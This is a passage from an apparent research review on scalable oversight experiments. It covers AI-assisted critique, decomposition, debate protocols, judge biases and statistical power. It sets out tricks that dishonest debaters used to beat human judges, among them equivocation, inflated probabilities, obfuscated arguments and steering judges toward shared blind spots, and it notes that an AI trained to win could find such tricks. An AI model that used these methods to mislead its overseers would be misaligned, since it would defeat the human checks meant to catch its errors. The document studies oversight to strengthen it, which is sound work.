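Later studies replaced human helpers with AI systems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight AI-written critiques. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The critiques people wrote with help were almost as likely to be valid as those they wrote alone (71% compared with 73%, as judged by the summary writers).

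Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The published data include the AI critiques each person saw, so researchers could separate the misses where no critique mentioned the flaw from those where one did but the person ignored it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but working alone they caught far fewer bugs than the AI critics. Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the unaided contractors' poor results, in order of importance, to short reviews, missing knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.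 Researchers could test this ranking by paying some contractors to write longer reviews and giving other code to specialists in the relevant library. Bugs that specialists also missed after long reviews would be the most likely to reflect a limit of the task itself.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of skill and decomposition directly. Expert and non-expert programmers repaired faulty AI-written solutions to 30 problems. The solutions were either in their original form or split into simpler functions.

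| Programmers | Original program | Decomposed program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30% repaired | 63% repaired |
| Experts | 57% repaired | 90% repaired |

With decomposed programs, non-experts failed on 11 problems and experts on 3. Experts therefore repaired at least 8 of the 11 programs that non-experts couldn't, using the same kind of decomposition, which points to participant weakness. However, everyone could see the whole program, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if each saw only one piece.

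Wen and colleagues also found that people asked to predict which of two decompositions would be more helpful were right only 49.5% of the time. Experimenters should therefore be wary of judging a decomposition just by looking at it.

More recent work gives reasons to record and check the split. Xu and colleagues tested a system in which an AI divided up a question and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. On questions about long stories, it passed on only about one part for every 20 questions, so Xu and colleagues attributed the benefit there to the way the split focused people's attention. Without the record, it would have been natural to attribute the benefit to people's answers to the parts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a study of AI models without human participants, used splits that the researchers had checked by hand, so that bad splits would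 not confound the comparison. Studies with human participants could also check their splits by hand.

### Two error rates for each check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish two ways in which a false claim can survive a check. The check may be unable to expose the error even when the person carries it out correctly, or the person may carry it out wrongly. Let q be the probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c the probability that the person executes it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

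1 − c(1 − q).

The remedy for a high q is a better check, while the remedy for a low c is training, time or better tools. For example, suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, when in fact it breaks one. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has only a 1% chance of finding the problem, so q is 99%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organiser executes each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks before the risk of accepting a false claim falls to 5%. Even an organiser who made no mistakes would need 299, so training can't make up for such a weak check.

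To estimate the two rates, an experimenter can have experts redo a random sample of steps under the same information limits as the original workers. This resembles replacing one role in a debate, but only one step needs repeating. Two or three experts should work separately, without knowing the final verdict, before settling any differences. They should first have the same time limit as the workers and then as long as they need, to show whether the time limit caused the errors.

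In the following invented example, the experimenter knows from the full text that 100 sampled steps are false.

| | Experts reject | Experts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers reject | 68 | 3 | 71 |
| Workers accept | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the experts' answers represent correct execution, q is 20%. The workers' answers differ from the experts' on 15 steps, so their slip rate is 15% and c is 85%. The formula gives a maximum of 32%. The observed figure is 29% because three slips happened to produce the right answer. If the workers were as careful as the experts, they would accept 20 false steps instead of 29. Reducing the number further would require a different split or more information.

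The sample should also include true steps. If experts reject many of these, the workers are probably not getting enough evidence to recognise a true claim.

These estimates are averages, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate does not guarantee the same reliability against an AI system that tries to make checks hard to carry out. Expert re-runs can therefore support the possibility or deployment claim, but not the robustness claim. Nobody has yet measured either rate for people using this protocol, and the paper's simulations involved only AI models. For a human study, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing a single review of the whole claim, smaller checks with fixed evidence, and smaller checks with evidence on request. This would separate the benefit of splitting the work from the benefit of talking to the AI.

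### How small slips add up

A low slip rate can still ruin a long chain of steps. If workers slip on 3% of steps and the slips are independent, they complete all 20 steps of a task correctly with probability

0.97²⁰ = 54%.

Halving the slip rate to 1.5% raises this to 74%. If experts make no slips and the final answer is still wrong, the error comes from the decomposition.

The calculation can reveal a bad decomposition even without a complete expert re-run. Suppose workers do every step correctly on 54% of questions, but only 35% of the final answers are right. Then workers made no mistakes on at least 19% of questions but still got the wrong final answer. The true figure could be higher, because workers can make a mistake and still reach the right answer.

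The 54% is uncertain. If the slips were concentrated in a few tasks, many more tasks would be free of them. Estimating the slip rate precisely also requires a large sample. With 6 slips in 200 steps, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%. Across that range, the chance of completing 20 steps correctly falls from 75% to 27%.

Having three people do each two-option step and taking the majority answer would reduce a 3% slip rate to about 0.3%, and all 20 steps would then be correct 95% of the time. This works only if their mistakes are independent. Voting does little for a step that misleads everyone, so if accuracy stays low after voting, the way the task was split into steps may be at fault.

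Adding steps does not always make a review less reliable, because smaller checks may be easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues compare one complete check of a matrix multiplication with five easier random checks, using assumed figures. With the five checks, the maximum risk of accepting a false result falls from 6.2% to 3.3%, while the maximum risk of rejecting a true one rises from 6.2% to 8.9%.

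### Steps on which experts disagree

Expert re-runs depend on each step having a correct answer that experts can recognise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this will often be false for research on AI safety. For example, a sub-question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this even after careful thought, so there is no well-defined error rate to measure. According to the paper, decomposition can still help if each sub-question is easier to judge than the original, but how often that is true is an open question.

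The problem already appeared in Ought's experiments with film reviews, which are much simpler. In 5 of the 12 cases where the procedure rejected a claim counted as true, it was ambiguous whether the claim was true.

Experimenters can still measure slips on the steps where experts independently agree. For the other steps, they should report how often experts disagree with each other, as a standard for judging the workers. If two experts disagree on 14% of steps and a worker disagrees with an expert on 15%, the worker is hardly less reliable than another expert, and calling the 15% a slip rate would be misleading.

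Disagreement between experts matters most when it changes the final answer. An experimenter can test this by substituting each expert's answers to the disputed steps in turn and recombining the results. If the final answer depends on which expert is used, better-trained workers will not settle the question. Under the definitions used here, that is a limit of the protocol until somebody finds a way to split the question that avoids the disputed judgement.

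Combining sub-answers can also produce an error when every sub-answer is reasonable. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that an AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Experts who re-examined each study separately might find no mistakes, so at least one expert re-run should include the step that combines the answers.

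## Failures that persist with skilled participants

A single reliable lie would refute the robustness claim, so an experimenter testing the claim has to search for one. Skilled people argue for wrong answers however they like. When one of them wins, the experimenter explains the trick to the judges and the honest side, then lets the liar try it again. If the trick still works on practised people who have been warned about it, inexperience and inattention are poor explanations for the failure, and the protocol is probably at fault.

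High average accuracy can hide such a trick. Suppose a hundred people take turns as the dishonest debater. Judges are right 90% of the time against 99 of them, but only 20% of the time against the last, who has found the trick. Average accuracy is still 89%, which would look like a large improvement over the 74% in consultancy. But training an AI system to win debates would reward it whenever it found the trick, so accuracy could fall towards 20%. This is why Irving and Askell cared whether the winning strategy is honest.

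A team searching for tricks that help liars win can also conclude quickly that a protocol fails. If judges are right 90% of the time, a liar will win five or more debates in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. But a team that tries a hundred tricks in ten debates each has a 15% chance of seeing this at least once by luck. It should repeat any winning trick on new questions with new judges.

### The OpenAI debate experiments

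In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a search of this kind at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Experts debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

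The team originally planned to show finished debates to Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines. But the workers rushed, and the researchers suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters. They therefore brought in very able, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still did not work reliably. If weak judges had been the main problem, these changes should have largely solved it.

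After that, the team repeatedly ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side had won, and changed the rules. If a set of rules held up, they planned to attack it with harder questions, outside testers and a bounty for anyone who could break it. They also let the dishonest debater choose which disputed claim to examine next, so the rules had to work under unfavourable conditions.

The work continued in 2020, with several colleagues and contractors taking part in the debates (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*). By then the rules had grown considerably.

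| How a dishonest debater could win | Rule that the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Change the meaning of a phrase when challenged | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
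| Keep returning to the same question | Debaters give up part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Say 99.99% when the honest probability is 98% | A proper scoring rule replaces a simple win or loss |

The last trick would succeed 98% of the time if the judge rewarded whoever put more probability on what turned out to be true. A proper scoring rule penalizes the failures in the other 2% of cases heavily enough to remove that advantage.

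Judges recruited through the platform Positly still gave poor verdicts, which Barnes and Christiano blamed at least partly on inattention and weak critical reasoning. They introduced a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could reason but were unlikely to know the answers already. The screening took place before the debates, unlike the exclusions in the first sandwiching experiment.

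Both write-ups explain the failures through examples and give no accuracy figures for the debates. Some of the debaters had helped design the rules. The experiments are therefore good evidence that certain tricks exist, but don't show how often an outsider would find or use them.

Barnes has since argued for more experiments of this type, with well-informed and well-trained judges who engage deeply. She wants the protocol to get the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is not enough for her, partly because it requires many participants, which forces researchers to make each debate cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said this standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones. Barnes gave no number in that exchange, but the 2019 target of more than 90% is a rough guide. The debates of Michael and colleagues (84%) and Khan and colleagues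 (88%) would both have fallen short of that target, despite beating consultancy.

### Ambiguous language and cross-examination

Narrowing each debate to a single claim stopped liars from changing the subject, but it made vague wording more useful to them. Suppose an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub. A liar says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does take up more space below the waterline after the air escapes, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it does not.

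A dishonest debater can defend each half of the argument by choosing the meaning that suits it. To point this out, an honest debater has to explain both meanings and their roles in the argument, but debaters had only 250 characters for an entire argument. Judges could not simply penalise vagueness, because honest debaters were also vague under this limit.

Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose a meaning early. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement, so the copy does not know which half of the argument the honest debater will attack. If the copy always says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it always includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

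Unlike an AI system, a person can't be copied in this way. One substitute is to go back to the original statement whenever an answer surprises the other side and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another is to have a teammate answer the question after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement. The teammate has to rely on the debater's notes, so both teammates have a reason to agree in advance on what the notes mean.

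Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. The same judges could detect an equivocation once the rules produced a short contradiction for them to read, so a failure with skilled judges under one set of rules does not necessarily mean that debate as a whole fails.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The next problem, the obfuscated argument, had no such remedy. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that a reliable test has shown to have factors, though nobody knows them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below a certain value and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number.

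Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain that the proof behind the test is much easier to check. The physics arguments worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying, and it would look much like an honest one. Honest arguments also became long and fragile. One for the iceberg puzzle had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

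Training the judges would not help if the honest debater cannot locate the mistake in an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. An honest debater who always knows which half contains the mistake can lead the judge to it in ten rounds, halving the argument each time. If the debater has to guess which half each time, ten rounds lead to the faulty step in one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the judge examines a correct step, rightly accepts it and names the wrong winner.

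A perfect judge would do no better. Checking 20 random steps would reveal the mistake 2% of the time. If half of all such arguments are sound, finding 20 correct steps raises the probability that this one is sound from 50% to 50.5%. Judges who learned to distrust every long argument would also reject the sound ones. With these debaters, the failure comes from the protocol, because the decisive information never reaches the judge.

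Better debaters might still help. A reader of the post suggested that the honest side could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious type. One of the researchers answered that an expert's suspicion may come from a feel for physics problems gained by doing many of them, which is hard to justify to a layperson. But Barnes later acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence.

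The researchers had also not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, which would be a fairly cheap experiment. Physicists who took no part in the debates could read the arguments, some sound and some flawed, with as much time as they wanted. If they found most of the flaws within an hour, that would suggest the original failures were due more to the honest debaters than to debate itself.

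### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol that does not require the honest side to locate the flaw. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate seems too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

A prover who lies without knowing where the mistake is can't tell which estimates are wrong. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, and an estimator with computing power similar to the prover's can provably do this. A lying prover can therefore expect almost no reward.

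The difficulty is making sure that honest provers can win. The proof requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If the estimator puts each step at 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is more stable because it still holds if a few of them are weak. Without stability, the protocol still discourages lying, but an honest prover may be unable to defend a true answer. It is unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. Barnes admired the formal result but doubted that it solved her physics examples.

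No published study seems to have tested the protocol with people, and Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical work on debate. People could play both roles, but a study should first check two of the theory's assumptions, that participants can state probabilities precisely enough for small differences to be meaningful and that they can recognise when two pieces of evidence are independent.

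### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Some failures persist even though the judges could, in principle, find the mistake. In Study 2 of *Confirmation bias*, where research guidance brought no overall advantage, Recchia and colleagues used 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task reliably. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question, and recorded their screen during about 20 minutes of online research on each one. They stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after the research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

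Participants became more confident in the system's wrong answers after their research, when good research should have made them less confident. They did move further towards the system's answers when these were right. This pattern held even among participants who could earn a bonus for each correct answer. Participants with and without the bonus were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted all the system's answers.

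Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the system's claims. For example, an answer about contract law might cite a real rule but misapply it. Looking up the rule would confirm that it exists, but not that the answer's conclusion is right. But easily found web pages may also be misleading on the questions that misled GPT-4. If the ten people who searched without AI help also moved towards the wrong answers on those questions, the web pages would be at least part of the cause.

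The scores of those ten people suggest that seeing the system's answers did affect how participants scored. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 and 6 points in the main groups. Seeing the same answer first may have moved the scores of both good and poor researchers towards the system's own accuracy. Such a small group is weak evidence for this, but the two high scores do show that some people could find most of the answers online. An obvious change to test is hiding the system's answer until the judge has done some research.

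### Steering towards shared errors

Confirmation bias is one of many errors that people tend to make in the same direction. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention several others in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. An irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer. People's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. People also often stop searching when they find an answer that seems good enough. Researchers have rarely studied these effects in judgements of open-ended text, so it is hard to say how much they matter in a debate.

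A rare error can matter a great deal if debaters can choose when it occurs. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that they can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. This is also the weak point of Irving's proposal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose judges are wrong on 2% of ordinary questions. If a dishonest debater can make 30% of debates depend on questions that judges get wrong, judges will be wrong in at least 30% of debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 2%.

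Experimenters can look for steering by recording the small question that decided each debate. New judges then answer these questions, mixed with a random sample of questions on the same topics, without seeing the debates. If the judges are wrong far more often on the questions from the debates, the debaters have probably found a blind spot.

This only works where somebody knows the right answers. Irving's own remedy lets one debater overrule a small fraction of human judgements, and it requires an estimate of how often people are wrong. The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could get that estimate for questions without an answer key. Irving suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise the fraction until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He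 conceded that this was not a great option, since it sets the fraction by what is competitive instead of what is safe.

### Juries as a test and a remedy

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy, which is to have a jury judge each debate. Pooling the jurors' verdicts removes errors they make independently but makes the errors they share more likely. In this invented example, 80% of the questions are ordinary, and each juror is right about them 70% of the time. The other 20% trigger a common bias, and each juror is right about them only 30% of the time. The jurors' errors are otherwise independent.

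| Judges | Ordinary questions | Questions that trigger the bias | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Majority of 7 | 87% | 13% | 72% |
| Majority of 51 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises with jury size, but a liar who could steer every debate towards the bias would beat a jury of seven 87% of the time and a single judge 70% of the time. Researchers who measured only average performance would recommend a larger jury and miss this weakness.

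The same pattern makes a jury useful for diagnosis. If an experimenter shows a failed debate to more people and the majority gets it right, the original judge probably made an individual mistake. If adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong, either the jurors share a bias or the debate would mislead almost anyone. Having a specialist read the same transcript would help tell these two explanations apart.

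Carro and colleagues tested several ways of pooling human verdicts. Votes that gave more weight to confident judges were right 65.3% of the time after the debates, compared with 62.5% for simple majorities. These percentages are consistent with 72 groups, so the difference would be only two groups. Still, confidence was plausibly informative. Among people who judged individually, about 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

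These results are too imprecise to show how many errors the judges shared. If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, their majority will be right 66% of the time. The observed majority accuracy of 62.5% is a little lower, as it would be if the judges shared some errors, but the margin of error is about 11 points.

Discussing a debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. People who read a debate and then talked about it in small groups were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI systems, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

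Carro and colleagues also ran panels made up entirely of AI judges, some of which show the effects of shared errors. They gave the judges true or false beliefs through written instructions. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. In panels of seven that mixed different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models alone. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

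Carro and colleagues assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so none of these juries faced an opponent who was looking for their weaknesses. As they acknowledge, their results therefore concern average performance, not the worst case. A stricter test would let skilled liars study a jury's past mistakes and choose which false claims to defend, then compare the jury with its individual members on those claims. If the jury did worse than its members, the liars would have found an error that most of the jurors share, and adding similar jurors would make that error easier to exploit.

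## Sample size and statistical power

In a small experiment, a real benefit can easily fail to show up by chance, so a disappointing result may have nothing to do with the protocol or the participants.

Take the accuracies from the New York University study, 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, and assume that they are exactly true. An experiment comparing the two protocols can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists, and a false negative is a failure to find a real one. Researchers usually limit false positives to 5%, by calling a difference significant only if equally good protocols would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, and the usual target is 80%. The number of independent verdicts needed under each protocol is then

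n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false positives and 0.84 to 80% power. For 84% and 74%, n is about 256. Halving the difference roughly quadruples it.

| Verdicts under each protocol | Power to detect the 10-point advantage | Average estimate among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 21 points |
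| 100 | 42% | 15 points |
| 154 and 96, as in the New York study | 46% | 15 points |
| 256 | 80% | 11 points |
| 500 | 97% | 10 points |

With 50 verdicts under each protocol, more than three in four experiments would miss a 10-point advantage for debate. If a reader initially thinks debate is equally likely to have that advantage or none, a non-significant result should raise their probability of no advantage from 50% to only 55%. The same result with 256 verdicts under each protocol should raise it to 83%. After the smaller experiment, it is too early to ask whether the protocol or the judges were at fault, because there may have been no failure.

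### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Michael and colleagues' result was barely significant (p = 0.04). If the true percentages were the ones they observed, their experiment had a power of about one half, as with any barely significant result, and about half of all repetitions would not reach significance. A replication of the same size that found nothing significant would therefore be weak evidence against their finding.

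The last column of the table shows that underpowered experiments exaggerate the effect when they do reach significance. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a difference has to be at least about 10 points to be significant. If debate's true advantage were 5 points, only about 15% of such experiments would reach significance, and their estimates would average 13 points. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through a more extreme case in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), where power is 10% and the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

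The 10-point estimate may be too high, so anyone planning a replication should allow for a smaller effect. If the true advantage is 6 points, 256 verdicts under each protocol give only 38% power, and reaching 80% takes about 740 under each. Inattentive judges raise the required number further, because their guesses shrink the measured difference.

### Several verdicts from the same judge

The figure of 256 assumes that the verdicts are independent, as they would be if a new judge gave each one. Verdicts from one judge tend to resemble each other because some judges are better than others. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between judges. If each judge gives m verdicts under a single protocol, the required number of verdicts grows by the design effect,

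1 + (m − 1)r.

With 20 verdicts per judge and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the experiment needs 500 verdicts under each protocol instead of 256. That requires 25 judges for debate and another 25 for consultancy. At accuracies near 80%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judges soon adds little power. A judge's verdicts are never worth more than 1/r independent ones, which is 20 in this example, so an experiment with fewer than 13 judges per protocol could not reach 80% power however many verdicts each judge gave.

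Michael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their main test treats the debates as independent, although this is not strictly true. They drew several questions from the same story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each condition. Estimates from their follow-up analysis, which allowed for differences between judges, imply that r is about 0.03 for human debate and 0.09 for human consultancy, though 19 participants are too few to measure either well.

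Verdicts on the same topic can be correlated even when each judge is used only once. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 92 people judged one debate each, but the debates covered only ten topics. If verdicts on the same topic had a correlation of 0.05, the 92 verdicts would provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The researchers did not allow for such correlation when they tested the debate group's improvement, but they did when they analyzed judges' answers about a different subtopic after the debate.

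A within-subject design recovers most of the statistical power lost to repeated verdicts, because it compares judges with themselves. If each judge in the example gives ten verdicts on debates and ten on consultancies, 25 judges are enough in total, instead of 50. The reduction is smaller if some judges gain more from debate than others. Estimates from Michael and colleagues suggest that the gain varies between judges with a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would raise the number of judges needed from 25 to about 33.

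### Why more judges cannot replace more questions

Debate may also help more on some questions than on others. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about questions of a certain kind has only a sample of them, just as the participants are only a sample of possible judges. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for experiments that sample both. When every judge uses both protocols and every question appears under both, their formula for the uncertainty of the difference amounts to

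(standard error)² = G²/J + H²/Q + 4V/N.

J is the number of judges, Q the number of questions and N the total number of verdicts. G is the standard deviation of debate's advantage across judges, H is its standard deviation across questions, and V is the remaining variance of a single verdict. Recruiting more judges reduces the terms containing J and N but leaves H²/Q unchanged.

The next table continues the example with 20 verdicts per judge. It assumes that all judges gain equally from debate and that the questions are equally hard overall. Debate's advantage averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions, and V is 0.15.

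| Questions | 25 judges | 100 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 55% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| 200 | 76% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

With 20 questions, even an unlimited number of judges gives a power of only 61%. An experiment with 25 judges and 50 questions has the same power. Judd and colleagues find that many researchers don't expect this limit, and cite a review of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. If judges and questions vary about equally, they advise enlarging whichever sample is much smaller. If judges have no time for more questions, different judges can answer different questions. Choosing very similar questions would also raise the power, but the result would apply only to questions of that narrow type.

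Ignoring the variation between questions can also produce false positives. Suppose debate has no advantage on average but helps on some questions and hurts on others, with the same standard deviation of 20 points. An experimenter with 100 judges and 20 questions who treats all 2,000 verdicts as independent would find a significant difference nearly half the time, depending on which questions were sampled. Recruiting more judges would make false positives more common, because the calculated margin of error would shrink while the real one hardly changed.

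The analysis by Michael and colleagues that allowed for differences between judges did not allow for differences between questions. Their 154 debates covered roughly 107 questions, so the problem is much less severe than it would be with 20 questions. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, questions varied far more than participants did. The standard deviation of the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants.

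### Testing whether the effect depends on ability

Telling protocol failure from participant weakness often depends on estimating an interaction, the difference between a protocol's effect on able judges and its effect on less able ones. An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect because it is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half of the judges. Gelman shows that when the two groups are equal in size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect.

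The table applies this to the example, assuming independent verdicts and equal numbers of able and less able judges. Debate's average advantage is 10 points in every row.

| Advantage for less able judges | Advantage for able judges | Interaction | Verdicts needed under each protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 25 points | 30 points | About 115 |
| 0 points | 20 points | 20 points | About 256 |
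| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | About 1,000 |
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points | About 4,100 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times. Gelman thinks half is a sensible default, but in a 2023 post explaining the rule he stresses that this is an assumption. If a treatment works in only one group, the interaction is no harder to detect than the average effect. Irving and Askell's threshold idea predicts an even larger interaction relative to the average effect, since debate would harm the weaker judges, as in the first row. An experiment of ordinary size could detect such a reversal but would reveal very little about smaller interactions. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports that when a treatment's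 main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 participants, one of 0.3 takes 2,656 and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

Experimenters often run into this problem in a second study. Suppose the first study showed that debate helps trained judges by 10 points, using 256 verdicts under each protocol. The second adds untrained judges, to show that debate doesn't help them. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, keeping 256 verdicts in each group would reduce the power from 80% to 51%, even if the benefit disappears completely for untrained judges. Each of the four groups would need about 512 verdicts. If the benefit is only 70% smaller for untrained judges, each group would need about 1,000.

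These figures also hold only if the experimenter knows which judges are able. With the spread of ability assumed in the earlier screening example, scores on a 25-question pretest mostly reflect luck. Dividing judges by those scores would put many of them in the wrong group, and the interaction would appear only about half as large as it is. The number of verdicts needed in the third row would rise from 1,000 to about 3,800, or to about 1,700 with a 100-question pretest. Randomly assigning judges to training avoids this problem because the experimenter knows who received it.

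The experimenter should also choose between percentage points and log-odds before collecting data, because an interaction can have opposite signs on the two scales, as Uri Simonsohn discusses in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017). If debate raises less able judges' accuracy from 50% to 70% and more able judges' accuracy from 80% to 93%, the less able judges gain more in percentage points (20 against 13) but less in log-odds (0.85 against 1.20).

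### Showing that a protocol does not help

To claim that a protocol does not help, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the experimenter must choose the smallest difference that would matter. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) lists this smallest effect size of interest among the things to consider when planning a sample. If it is 5 points, the experimenter runs two tests, one to rule out an advantage of 5 points or more and one to rule out a disadvantage of 5 points or more. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

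Showing that debate changes accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction takes about 1,100 independent verdicts under each protocol for 80% power, if accuracy is near 80% and the protocols are exactly equal. If debate is 2 points better, the number doubles to about 2,200, because the true difference is closer to the 5-point limit. Showing only that debate's benefit is below 5 points, without ruling out harm, takes about 790.

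An ordinary test can serve a similar purpose if the experiment is large enough. McKay et al. (2023), in *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research*, explain that a non-significant result from a study with 95% power for some effect rules out effects of that size or larger, with a 5% error rate. In the example of 84% against 74%, reaching 95% power takes about 425 verdicts under each protocol.

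By this standard, some published findings of no difference are inconclusive. With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Michael and colleagues summarised this as no difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points in favour of consultancy to 11 in favour of debate. That range includes the 10-point advantage for debate they found with human debaters.

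Carro and colleagues compared people who answered the same question before and after a debate with people who answered a different question on the same topic afterwards. Final accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, which they took as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. At one end, people who answered a different question would have scored about 44%, so debate might not have helped them at all.

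The second study by Recchia and colleagues gives much stronger evidence of equivalence. Participants with research guidance averaged 73% and those without it 74%, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points. If the 106 participants were split about evenly, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +1 points, well within a limit of 5. It would stay within that limit even if the effect of the guidance varied between the 48 questions with a standard deviation of 10 points.

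The result is precise enough to conclude that the guidance had little effect on average accuracy for these participants and similar questions. It does not show whether more able or better-trained people would have benefited.

### What published oversight studies could detect

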